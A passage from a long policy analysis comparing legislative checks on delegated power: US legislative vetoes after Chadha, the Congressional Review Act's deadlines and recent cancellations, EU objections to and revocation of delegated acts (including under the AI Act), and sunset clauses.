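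The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Hechinger v. MWAA*, finding the airport board unconstitutional even after the 1991 amendments had replaced its veto with a power to make recommendations. If the airport authority rejected a recommendation, it had to report to Congress and wait 60 days. The court relied partly on the fact that congressional leaders controlled the board's membership. It distinguished the contract cases because a bidder, not Congress, started the freeze on a contract, and the contracting agency could override it, while the airport authority had no way to proceed during the delay. Congress abolished the board in 1996.

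The safest design under these rulings is a fixed delay that starts when the delegate reports or an outsider complains, with an exception for urgent cases. The exception weakens the control because the delegate will usually decide what is urgent.

### Vetoes that no court would enforce

Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes after 1983. Fisher counted more than 200 new ones by October 1992, and a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. Most of those Fisher counted require an agency to get approval from specified committees, often the Appropriations Committees, which write the annual spending bills. Congress is still adding them. *H.R. 8495* (2026), a House spending bill for fiscal 2027, would let the Internal Revenue Service move up to 5 percent of its funds between accounts only if the two Appropriations Committees approved in advance.

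Presidents often object when they sign these provisions. In 1991 George H. W. Bush declared that he would treat a set of them as having "no legal force or effect". Agencies often comply anyway, because they must ask the same committees for money every year.

In the 1980s, for example, Congress set spending limits on some NASA programs and let the agency exceed them if the Appropriations Committees agreed. President Reagan objected to such committee vetoes in 1984. The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both the veto and NASA's authority to exceed the limits, so that the agency would need a new law each time it wanted to spend more. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then proposed a compromise in a letter to the committees. Congress would take the limits and the veto out of the statute, and NASA would promise not to exceed the limits without the committees' approval.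 The promise had no legal force, but Fisher reported in 1993 that NASA was still keeping it.

The White House budget office had a similar fight over foreign aid. In 1987 its director, James Miller, challenged a rule that the administration needed committee approval to move aid money between accounts. He backed down when the House committee threatened to remove the permission to move money as well. He tried again the next year, and Congress removed both the approval rule and the permission. In 1989 the two sides agreed that the administration would notify the committees and wait 15 days before moving money. The administration knew it might lose the permission if it ignored an objection.

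The committees refused to let the grant survive without its condition, as Rehnquist had wanted the Court to do. They could do this because spending permissions expire and agencies need new ones. A committee has no such hold over a permanent statute, because the President can veto a bill to repeal or amend it.

It is unclear whether agencies still comply as reliably. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that committee vetoes "still work", citing research by the political scientist Michael Berry. Yet DeLauro and Murray (2025), the senior Democrats on the two Appropriations Committees, complained to the budget office of a "widespread failure" by agencies to send the committees the spending plans required by law.

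Navy CRF's *Congressional appropriators criticize VA’s unapproved funding moves* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs also moved money in 2025 without calling the move a "reprogramming", which would have required the committees' approval. The department instead sent lawmakers a summary of its decisions. A delegate can easily avoid a veto that applies only when it gives its decision a particular name.

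Congress tightened some of the rules in response. Education Week (2026) reported that the fiscal 2026 budget law restricts moving money between programs much more explicitly than before. The budget office said the 2026 spending bills had compromised none of its authority, according to AlterNet's *Republicans in Congress quietly voted for backdoor effort to tie Trump's hands* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, says the administration has continued to interfere with funding.

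Much of this evidence comes from the President's opponents, and it concerns missing reports and disputed transfers more than open defiance of a committee's refusal. Still, it suggests a weakness in the arrangement Fisher described. A committee can punish an agency only if its majority is willing to, and losing permission to move money matters less to an administration that believes it can move or withhold the money anyway.

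### Did *Chadha* shift power to the President?

Postell thinks it did, and he argues that the Court should overrule the decision unless it is prepared to limit delegation. His legal argument develops White's. Courts allow Congress to delegate broad powers on the theory that agencies using them are not making law. If so, Postell argues, a chamber that cancels an agency's decision is not making law either, and does not need the agreement of the other chamber or the President. If the agency is making law, he argues, the delegation itself is unconstitutional.

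One objection, based on *Bowsher*, is that if cancelling a decision is not making law, it may be carrying out the law, which Congress may not do either. Postell answers that agencies often do something between the two, which he calls construction or specification. He argues that they settle details a statute leaves open, and that Congress could settle the same details without passing a new statute. No court has adopted this reasoning to revive the veto.

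Those who think *Chadha* mattered less point out that Congress seldom used its vetoes. Antonin Scalia, who opposed them before joining the Supreme Court, argued in 1981 that Congress had no time to review agency rules. Congress blocked none of the 11 decisions submitted under the 1975 energy law. In *Reassessing the Legislative Veto*, Bradley (2021) disputes the claim that the loss of the veto explains why presidents face too little constraint.

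However, rare use is weak evidence that the veto had little effect. In the earlier tariff example, a one-chamber veto keeps the President from moving policy at all, even though nobody uses it. Congress did sometimes use the veto. The Senate rejected Truman's plan for a Department of Welfare, and Congress overturned several campaign finance rules. Nobody can tell how many proposals agencies dropped because they expected a veto.

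Fisher's argument that workarounds preserved Congress's influence is strongest for annual spending. It applies much less to permanent powers over emergencies or tariffs, where a majority in each chamber has opposed the President in recent years and failed to stop him. Postell seems right about those powers.

Even so, the decision did not always help presidents, because Congress could replace the veto with a stricter control. In 1984 it replaced the one-house veto over reorganisation plans with a requirement that both chambers approve each plan, so either chamber could defeat a plan by doing nothing. The Reagan administration considered this so burdensome that it did not ask Congress to renew the reorganisation power after it expired.

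That left presidents without the authority Hoover had bargained for, but they still reorganised. In 2025 NOTUS reported that the Trump administration was overhauling the executive branch almost entirely without congressional approval. Republican Senator Bill Cassidy said that some of the restructuring "goes against the law". Hoover had accepted a veto because he thought he needed Congress's permission. When a president does not ask for permission, Congress has no such condition to enforce.

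## Cancelling agency rules by fast-track law: the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to report each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a quick way to cancel the rule by joint resolution. The resolution meets the test in *Chadha* because it passes both chambers and goes to the President, like any ordinary law. But this also means a President can veto it to protect his own agencies' rules.

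### The three clocks

An agency submits its finished rule to both chambers and usually publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule stands unless Congress acts. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026) describes the three periods that then begin.

Members of either chamber have 60 calendar days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting days when either chamber has adjourned by concurrent resolution. If a Senate committee has not acted on the resolution after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can petition to remove it from the committee. For 60 days of Senate session, a simple majority of senators can call up the resolution and bring it to a final vote. Opponents cannot filibuster it, so supporters do not need the usual 60 votes to end debate. The Act creates no comparable route in the House,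 where the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor.

The Senate counts only the days it is in session, so its 60-day period can last for months. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, decided that a management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument in Utah was a rule. The Senate's fast track for cancelling it stayed open until 11 June. No vote took place by then, and Aspen Public Radio's *Utah lawmakers have run out of time* (2026) reported that any later attempt would need 60 votes in the Senate.

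The Act fixes the wording of a resolution, so Congress can only reject a rule as a whole, not amend it. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorises it. If he vetoes the resolution, the rule stands unless Congress overrides the veto.

An agency might try to avoid review by submitting rules just before Congress goes home for the year. The Act therefore has a "lookback" provision. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days left in the session, the review periods start again in the next session, as if Congress had received the rule on that session's 15th day. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the lookback for 2025 covered rules submitted from 19 August. Members could probably introduce resolutions against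 those rules until late March 2026, and the Senate could use the fast track until late May. These estimates are unofficial because only the parliamentarians, who advise each chamber on procedure, can settle the dates.

The lookback matters most when a new Congress and a new President take over. In 2024 it began on 16 August, so the Congress that met in January 2025 could cancel rules that the Biden administration had submitted up to five months earlier.

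### One order from signature to cancellation

In January 2023 the Biden administration closed about 225,500 acres of national forest in Minnesota to mineral leasing for 20 years. The land lies upstream of the Boundary Waters, a lake wilderness on the Canadian border. Officials did not regard the closure, a public land order, as a rule and did not submit it to Congress. The 60-day period for introducing a resolution therefore neither began nor expired.

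Representative Pete Stauber of Minnesota introduced a resolution against the order on 12 January 2026. The resolution's title described the order as a rule submitted by the Bureau of Land Management. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, the resolution went through committee on 20 January and passed the House the next day by 214 votes to 208.

It then waited almost three months in the Senate. On 15 April opponents raised a point of order, a formal objection that the resolution did not qualify for the fast track. The Senate set the objection aside and voted 51 to 49 to take up the resolution, according to LegiList, another tracker. The resolution passed 50 to 49 on 16 April, reached the President on the 17th and became law on the 27th.

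That was 105 days after its introduction and more than three years after the order began. On the usual reading of the Act, Congress would have had to act against the order in 2023, when Biden could have vetoed the resolution.

### Whose rules Congress has cancelled

Congress cancelled only one rule in the Act's first 20 years, a Clinton administration rule on workplace ergonomics, in 2001. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 20 cancelled rules before 2025 and 22 more in that year. The Minnesota order brought the total to at least 43.

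| President when the agency acted | Rules cancelled | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 1 | George W. Bush |
| Obama | 15 | Trump |
| Trump, first term | 4 | Trump (1), Biden (3) |
| Biden | 23 | Trump |

Trump signed 39 of the 43 resolutions, or about 91 percent. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) put his share at 95 percent when the count was 38 of 42, but 38 of 42 is just over 90 percent.

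Two more cancellations may follow. In December 2026 the Senate passed resolutions to cancel federal approvals for California's rules on ships in port (51 votes to 46) and on harbour craft (50 to 39). Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026) reported that both were on their way to the President.

Presidents have vetoed 17 resolutions: Obama five, Trump one and Biden 11. Each veto kept in place a rule that the President's own administration had issued, and Congress overrode none of them.

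### Why the Act seldom restrains the delegate who made the rule

Of the 43 cancelled rules, 42 were issued under a different President from the one who signed the resolution cancelling them. The exception was a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in 2017, Trump's first year in office. The bureau was an independent agency, and its director was an Obama appointee.

The calendar that exposed Biden's late rules in 2025 also gave Congress a second chance to cancel Trump's rules from late 2025, but Trump could veto any resolution against them. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had forced votes on his administration's rules but had yet to pass a resolution by February 2026. In June the Senate rejected another Democratic resolution, against a Justice Department rule on quickly dismissing immigration appeals.

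The threat of cancellation influences when a president acts. Under Biden, the White House office that reviews regulations tried to finish the most important rules early in 2024, before the lookback began. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* credits this timing with saving the administration's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. Richard Revesz, a co-author, ran that office and was judging his own work, but his figures support the claim. During the lookback, agencies issued more than 100 major rules that had no court deadline, and Congress cancelled two of them.

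Agencies had to issue five of the rules cancelled in 2025 late in the presidential term because advocacy groups had sued for them and won court deadlines. The agencies now face the ban on issuing similar rules.

A president who worries about the Act has reason to finish his rules early in his last year, but little reason to change their content. A rule finished in the spring of an election year is normally safe from a hostile Congress. The president can veto a resolution cancelling it while he is in office, and by the time he leaves, the period for using the Act's fast-track procedure has passed.

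### What counts as a rule

Thirteen of the 22 cancellations in 2025 followed the usual pattern, in which a new Congress rejects rules issued late in the previous administration. The other nine concerned decisions that the Biden administration had never submitted to Congress, and they depended on treating those decisions as rules after they were made.

Three were waivers for California. Federal law generally prevents states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive that restriction for California if the state meets certain conditions. Other states may then adopt California's standards, and 17 states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of them. One of the three waivers would have let California effectively end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

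The Act applies to rules but not to orders. Roughly, a rule sets policy for the future, and an order decides a particular case. Biden's EPA treated the waivers as orders because they answered requests from one state. The GAO agreed about one waiver in 2023 and about all three in March 2025, after Trump's EPA had sent them to Congress as rules. The Senate parliamentarian reached the same conclusion in April.

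The House passed the resolutions anyway, on 30 April and 1 May. On 21 May the Senate decided by simple majority, in a series of procedural votes, that the waivers were rules, so the resolutions needed only a simple majority to pass. It passed them the next day, and Trump signed them on 12 June.

The six land-use plans reached Congress differently. They came from the Bureau of Land Management and set out where people may drill, mine or graze cattle on public land. Republicans asked the GAO whether such plans counted as rules, and in a series of opinions between June and September 2025 it said they did. The Senate's fast-track period started from each opinion. Congress cancelled all six plans, the oldest from 2022. Thirty-one legal scholars objected in an open letter that the GAO's view contradicted the long-standing understanding of such plans.

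Congress therefore relied on the GAO for the plans and overruled it on the waivers. It also began work on the Minnesota order before the GAO had given an opinion. Stauber said none was needed because the Biden administration should have sent the order to Congress.

### What the courts have done

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the waiver resolutions. They argued that the EPA's relabelling was unlawful and that the resolutions violated the separation of powers. The case was still pending in September 2026.

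The EPA submitted four more waivers on 12 June 2026 and two on 22 July. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told Townhall that the agency was fulfilling a "statutory obligation" (*Trump Admin Puts Two California EPA Waivers on the Firing Line*, 2026). California sued again over the four June waivers, this time in Washington, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell granted a preliminary injunction against the EPA.

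The Act bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Howell reasoned that this bar covered sending the waivers to Congress but not reclassifying them as rules, which she could review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. She thought the waivers were orders, since the EPA had followed the procedure for orders and each waiver had a single applicant. She also warned of a "slippery slope" if agencies could turn orders as much as 15 years old into rules.

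Howell's injunction could not protect the waivers themselves, because California had to show that a court could remedy its injury, and she held that she could not interfere with votes in Congress. She let the case proceed because reclassification had also deprived California of a licence-holder's procedural rights and forced it to spend money developing new regulations. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California's Clean Air Act Waivers* finds some of this reasoning hard to follow, and particularly doubts that the reclassification falls so clearly outside the Congressional Review Act.

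Later that month the House voted to cancel the two marine waivers, which were not among the four in the lawsuit. Ann Carlson, a professor of environmental law, told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute was in "uncharted territory" (*California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge*, 2026).

California's case is difficult because Congress could have cancelled every waiver by ordinary law. The resolutions passed both chambers and the President signed those from 2025, which is all the Constitution requires of a law. California's underlying complaint is that the Senate used a 51-vote procedure when its own practice called for 60 votes, and courts are generally reluctant to review how a chamber applies its own rules. If California wins, it will probably be because a court finds that the Act's definition of a rule limits Congress as well as agencies.

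### Arguments for and against the wider use

Conservative lawyers see the Act as a restraint on agencies that have taken over too much lawmaking. In a Heritage Foundation memorandum, *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, Larkin (2024) called it a valuable tool for that purpose and pointed to its use in Trump's first term. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which has lobbied for wider use since 2017, told Brugger that agencies should submit such actions so that elected officials answer for them.

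Their best argument is that agencies could evade the duty to submit rules if calling a decision an order, a plan or guidance exempted it from review. If Congress cancels such a decision years later, that is the result of the agency's own failure to report it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) recommends that agencies send Congress their guidance and land orders when they issue them, so that the review period starts and expires.

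Critics answer that the wider reading would reach back to 1996, when the Act began. Agencies have issued many plans and guidance documents since then without submitting them, because nobody thought they had to. Congress could now cancel any of them. The Regulatory Review adds that a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it, so if land-use plans are rules, those never submitted may never have been valid. That could unsettle decisions that relied on them, including oil and gas leases that the Act's supporters would want to keep.

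Critics also worry about the effect on the filibuster. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform expects Congress to keep widening the category of actions it can cancel under the Act until the Act "functionally becomes lawmaking". Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment committee, replied that she expected cases like the California waivers to be very rare. But the EPA sent Congress six more within a year and a half of the first three.

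The defenders are right that an agency can evade review by calling a rule an order, but it can also expose its predecessor's order to review by calling it a rule, as happened in 2025 and 2026. Someone other than the agency and the current majority in Congress has to decide whether an action is a rule or an order, and Congress gave up that check when it overrode the GAO and the parliamentarian.

In April 2026 the GAO suggested that Congress make a smaller change by defining the word "received" in the Act. It found that agencies often do not know when Congress has received a rule, because the Act does not define the word and Congress does not reliably confirm receipt.

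### Does the ban take back the decision or the power?

Cancelling a rule does not change the underlying statute, so the agency keeps its general authority. How much of that authority it can still use depends on the meaning of "substantially the same", which the Act does not define.

On a broad reading of the ban, cancelling a rule removes the agency's power over its subject. Stauber took this view when the President signed his resolution, saying that no Democratic president acting alone could ban mining in that part of the forest again (Office of Congressman Pete Stauber's *President Trump Signs Stauber Bill into Law, Ending Biden's Illegal Mining Ban* (2026)). On a narrow reading, the agency loses only the rule and close copies of it, and may try a different approach to the same problem. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has adopted a narrow reading, but other courts do not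 have to follow it and the Supreme Court has not ruled.

The narrow reading seems more convincing. Congress votes quickly on a resolution whose fixed wording members cannot amend, so it is hard to say that they also meant to repeal part of a statute. A broad ban would also be unworkable for some agencies. The Grand Staircase monument needs a management plan, and if Congress had cancelled the current one, its managers would have had to write another without knowing how different it had to be.

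Even a narrow ban on similar rules can remove most of an agency's power when the agency has few ways to use it. There are many ways to rewrite a plan covering roads, grazing and campsites, but a mining ban on specific land is nearly a yes-or-no decision. The Interior Department might try a 10-year mining ban on half the Minnesota acreage, but nobody could say in advance whether that would be legal.

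Taking power back from an agency is usually harder than granting it, and the ban also reverses this. After a change of party, a simple majority can cancel a rule with the new President's signature, but a later Congress that wants to restore the agency's authority will normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Signing mainly limits the new President's successors, because he did not want to use the power that way himself.

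## Objecting to and revoking delegated acts in the European Union

*Chadha* forbids either chamber of Congress to cancel an agency's decision alone, so Congress has to send its cancellations to the President. The European Union has no equivalent rule. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes EU laws and writes many of the detailed rules made under them. The laws need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Either the Parliament or the Council can vote on its own to block certain Commission rules or withdraw the power to make them, and the Commission cannot veto these decisions.

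Parliament and the Council obtained these controls gradually. *Delegated and Implementing Acts* (Craig, 2018) explains that the Council always knew it would have to delegate the detailed rules, but also that contentious choices could be hidden in them. It therefore made the Commission work with committees of national experts, who could refer a disputed draft to the Council. Parliament had little influence in this system and fought it in court and in negotiations. In 2006 a new scrutiny procedure let both institutions veto some Commission rules, but only on three legal grounds. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, they have been able to object to a new category of rules for any reason.

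### What the Commission may receive

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows an EU law to give the Commission power to adopt general rules, called delegated acts, that supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of the law. Parliament and the Council must settle the essential elements themselves. The law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

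The EU's Court of Justice decides disputes about which elements are essential, and it requires the answer to be based on objective factors that a court can review. Bellenghi and Vos (2024), in *Rethinking the Constitutional Architecture of EU Executive Rulemaking*, still consider the boundary between essential and non-essential elements ambiguous, because drawing it means separating political questions from technical ones.

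The law must also state the conditions attached to the power, and Article 290 lists two. The law may allow a delegated act to take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within a set period, and it may let either institution revoke the delegation. In 2010 Parliament described these as the most usual controls and suggested express approval as an alternative, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work. The right to object is a disapproval rule, so an act takes effect if neither institution votes.

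Lawmakers have used Article 290 heavily. Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, counted 270 laws that delegated power under it by April 2017, in 1,487 paragraphs. By then, the Commission had sent Parliament and the Council 545 delegated acts.

Parliament and the Council cannot block implementing acts, the Commission's other main kind of rule. National committees supervise these acts, and the two institutions may only tell the Commission that it has exceeded its powers. Lawmakers have wide discretion to choose between delegated and implementing acts, and they do not choose consistently. For example, the Commission updates the EU's list of authorised novel foods by implementing act, but Parliament can veto changes to the list of food additives under the 2006 procedure. As with rules and orders in the United States, a decision's category determines whether legislators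 can cancel it. But EU legislators choose the category when they write the law, so the Commission cannot relabel a decision later.

### How many votes an objection takes

Parliament can object to a delegated act or revoke a delegation only by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) gives one tenth of Parliament as 72 members, so there are 720 in all and an objection needs 361 votes. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against, and an objection supported by 340 members and opposed by 280 would fail.

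Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so absences make an objection harder to pass. In March 2026, 629 members took part in a vote on a resolution on EU law-making, which passed by 493 to 92 with 44 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality*. At that turnout, an objection would need the support of 57 percent of those taking part. The resolution asked for enough time to scrutinise delegated acts.

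The Council needs a qualified majority to object to a delegated act. Because it is not acting on a Commission proposal, the Treaty's stricter version applies, which requires 72 percent of member states (20 of the 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Any eight states can therefore prevent an objection by withholding their votes, as can a smaller group with more than 35 percent of the population.

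Each institution thus needs more votes to object than it usually needed to delegate. Parliament normally passes laws at first reading by a majority of votes cast, and the Council usually needs only 15 states with 65 percent of the population. But either institution can object or revoke alone, although both had to agree to delegate. The US Congress must meet a higher threshold in both chambers to take its power back.

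The period for objecting is also short, usually two months, though either institution can extend it by another two. When the Commission presented rules in July 2025 for calculating emissions from low-carbon hydrogen, the deadline had to move to November so that the whole Parliament could vote (Agence Europe's *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen* (2025)). Some laws also contain an urgency procedure, under which an act applies at once but the Commission must repeal it if either institution objects.

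Most acts never reach a contested vote. If Parliament and the Council tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect before the objection period ends. Parliament adopted a "high number" of these early clearances between 2019 and 2024, according to its *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. They covered three of nine delegated acts connected with the war in Ukraine.

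### Revoking the power

The EU's AI Act of 2024 delegates several rule-making powers to the Commission, including the power to add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems. Article 97 sets the conditions for using these powers. The EU amended the article in July 2026 through a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. Holistic AI's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation*, the company's copy of the amended text, lists 14 delegated powers, two of them new.

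Either Parliament or the Council can revoke any of these powers at any time without giving reasons. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision. Under the AI Act, revocation ends only the power named in the decision, so it need not be as drastic as Craig's term for it, "the nuclear option", suggests. Parliament could withdraw the power to change the list of high-risk uses and leave the other 13 in place.

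Some earlier laws encouraged institutions to give warning before revoking a delegation. The revocation clause in *Chapter VI General Provisions* of one 2010 law required an institution considering revocation to try to inform the other institution and the Commission beforehand, with its possible reasons. Article 97 has no such provision, so the institutions can move quickly, but the Commission has less opportunity to offer a compromise.

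Revocation does not affect the validity of delegated acts already in force. Suppose the Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, neither Parliament nor the Council objects in time, and Parliament later decides that the addition was a mistake. Revoking the power would stop further additions but leave this one in place. The Commission probably couldn't correct it either, since it would no longer have the power to amend the list. Parliament would then need a new law, which requires the Council's agreement and normally a proposal from the Commission.

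Revoking the power does not affect delegated acts "already in force", so an institution that opposes a particular act has to object before the objection period ends. Under Article 97 that period is three months, and either the European Parliament or the Council can extend it by three more. Revoking the power during the period might also stop the act, because the act is not yet in force, but the wording leaves this unclear. An institution that wants to block the act and end the delegation would be safer objecting as well as revoking.

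### A five-year limit that renews itself

The AI Act gives the 12 older powers a term of five years from 1 August 2024, and the two newer ones five years from 27 July 2026. Under a rule called tacit extension, the powers renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the current period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months before the end of the five-year term. It sends such reports under other laws too, including one in February 2026 on its powers under a 2006 directive (European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026)).

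For the older powers, the report is due by about 1 November 2028 and any opposition by about 1 May 2029. Parliament's five-year term also ends in mid-2029, so the deadline for opposition will fall shortly before an election, when members have little time for a technical file. If they miss it, the next Parliament will inherit powers extended to 2034.

Even after an extension, Parliament can revoke the powers at any time, so the right to oppose one adds almost nothing to the institutions' legal position. The five-year term is useful mainly because it requires a report and sets a date for reviewing it.

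If the Commission's delegated power expired unless lawmakers renewed it, Parliament and the Council would both have to pass a new law to continue it, and either could end it by doing nothing. Under tacit extension, the power continues unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it. The Commission does not even have to request the extension, whereas a US president must publish a notice each year to continue a national emergency. Article 290 requires every delegation to have a defined duration, and a tacitly renewable five-year term meets that requirement in form but works much like a permanent grant.

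The Treaty sets majorities for objecting and revoking but does not mention extensions. The same majorities presumably apply to extensions, but a careful drafter would state this in the law.

### How often Parliament and the Council object

Formal objections are rare. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, counted 27 between 2006 and 2016, including those under the older scrutiny procedure. Later counts cover only delegated acts.

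| Period and type of rule | Parliament | Council | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2016, older scrutiny procedure | 8 | 12 | Kaeding and Stack |
| To 2016, delegated acts | 5 | 2 | Kaeding and Stack |
| To April 2017, delegated acts | 6 | 2 | Kaeding |
| To 2024, delegated acts | 14 | 7 | Bellenghi and Vos |

Kaeding and Stack report that Parliament's 13 vetoes were under 0.8 percent of its files and the Council's 14 were 0.2 percent of the cases it received. These percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that Parliament was four times as active. Kaeding's later study is easier to compare because it uses the same 545 delegated acts for both institutions. Parliament blocked about 1.1 percent of them and the Council about 0.4 percent.

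Kaeding also found that members of Parliament considered objections to 33 of the 545 acts. Sixteen of these objections failed in committee, 11 failed in the full Parliament, and six succeeded. The successful ones concerned, among other things, information for buyers of packaged investment products, cadmium in lighting and displays, baby food, and a list of high-risk countries outside the EU.

The six also included a definition of engineered nanomaterials. Parltrack's summary of an objection on nanomaterials in food shows why such a definition mattered. EU law requires a "[nano]" label on some foods, and the Commission's proposed definition would have covered an ingredient only if at least 50 percent of its particles were small enough. The European Food Safety Authority had suggested considering a lower threshold, such as 10 percent, because of uncertainty about safety. Parliament objected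 that the 50 percent figure lacked a sound scientific basis. The threshold was technical, but it decided what shoppers would be told, and the Council had feared that choices like this would go unnoticed in the detail.

The Council's first objection, in 2013, concerned access to the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments disputed some definitions and wanted the rules to bind the Commission and EU agencies as well as member states. They also wanted more freedom to organise their national authorities.

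These counts cover only objections. Kaeding mentions no revocations in the first seven years of delegated acts, but he was not looking for them, and it remains unclear whether either institution has ever revoked a delegation.

### Why objections are rare

Kaeding and Stack use research on the old US legislative veto to suggest two explanations for why Parliament rarely objects. The first is that the Commission changes its drafts when it expects an objection, because it has a weaker democratic mandate than Parliament and dislikes public defeats. The second is that objecting takes too much work. Members have to master a technical text, get an objection through committee and onto the agenda, and find 361 votes, all within about four months and with few staff.

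Kaeding and Stack think vetoes are rare both because the Commission changes its drafts to avoid them and because members find it too hard to object. They think the veto mainly affects private bargaining. Anyone copying the EU's design needs to know which explanation matters more. Rare use is a sign of success if the Commission is changing its drafts for fear of a veto, but if members find it too hard to object, the Commission can ignore most complaints.

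There is some evidence of bargaining. Parliament's economic committee publicly discusses one or two delegated acts a month, and its members press for changes while EU financial agencies are still consulting on drafts. Kaeding also cites two cases, on animal testing and on seatbelts for children in aircraft, in which committees withdrew draft objections after the Commission promised changes, though only in a later revision. His source for both cases is a 2009 study, so they concern the older procedure.

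The Council rarely objects to delegated acts, partly because governments can raise problems early. The Commission agreed in 2016 to consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. In a 2026 memorandum on climate rules, for example, the Commission reported that it had taken its expert group's observations into account. Parliament may also send experts to the expert meetings but seldom does, and those it sends are usually staff.

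This early influence does not depend entirely on the veto. In 2021 the Council used its non-binding right to criticise an implementing act for the first time, and the Commission dropped the provisions the Council disliked. In 2017 Parliament criticised a draft act renewing approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, but the Commission renewed the approval for five years anyway. Parliament probably needs a binding veto more than the Council does.

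Parliament has objected to implementing acts more than 80 times, far more often than to delegated acts, although the Commission can ignore those objections. Objecting to an implementing act takes only a majority of votes cast, which supports the view that the 361-vote threshold for delegated acts is a serious obstacle. But the Commission also has less reason to compromise over implementing acts, which leaves members with more to object to. Many of the objections concerned genetically modified crops and pesticides, on which Parliament and the Commission disagree more than on most subjects.

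Voting records would help separate the explanations. If many of the 11 objections that failed in the full Parliament received more votes for than against, the threshold would be blocking majorities that wanted to act, whereas it would matter less if most were voted down by a majority. Kaeding does not give the vote totals.

Researchers could also compare the Commission's drafts with the final acts, but they would need to trace who asked for each change. For example, the Commission revised its 2025 hydrogen rules between the spring draft and the July version, and some members still tried to block them. The revisions might have answered the concerns of Parliament, governments or industry.

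Parliament has up to six months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, compared with the usual four. Researchers could also use such differences to test whether lack of time is the main obstacle to objecting. If it is, members should object more often under laws with longer periods, after accounting for how controversial the subjects are.

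## Setting an expiry date

The EU's AI Act delegates authority for a five-year term that renews automatically, so opponents need the votes to stop the renewal. With a true expiry date, supporters need the votes, because the authority ends unless they pass a new law. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that the difference matters a great deal because passing any law is hard.

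Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes specific provisions, which end all or part of one statute, from general sunset laws, which make a legislature review many agencies or programs on a schedule and reauthorise those it wants to keep. Some US states have general laws, while Congress has mostly written expiry dates into particular statutes.

Legislatures passed temporary laws before the term "sunset clause" existed. By the 1770s most colonial legislatures had committees that reported on temporary laws due for renewal. The First Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without one, the President or a single chamber could block the repeal, the problem Gorsuch described in the tariff case more than two centuries later. James Madison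 proposed an expiry date and won.

### What an expiry date should achieve

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist* 26, one of the essays urging ratification. He argued that Congress would have to reconsider the army at least every two years and vote in front of its constituents, and that the opposition could regularly warn the public. Gersen finds this argument plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then examine it less closely at each renewal, so a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy going.

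Gersen's own case for temporary laws is largely that they let legislators learn. Legislators who respond to a new danger know little about it, and an expiry date makes them decide again when they know more. He therefore thinks temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks, and tests this argument on the laws passed after the attacks of September 2001.

In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker worry that an agency may apply a decades-old grant of power to a problem the statute's drafters never considered, a use Congress may never have voted on. They want Congress to return to reauthorising statutes regularly, with expiry dates to force a vote.

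Kysar (2011) is much more sceptical, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates seldom give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and do not restrain spending as supporters hope. The spending argument depends on how Congress measures cost. If it counts only the first ten years, a permanent program costing $10 billion a year is counted as $100 billion, whatever it costs later. A program that expires every ten years has its full cost counted again at each renewal.

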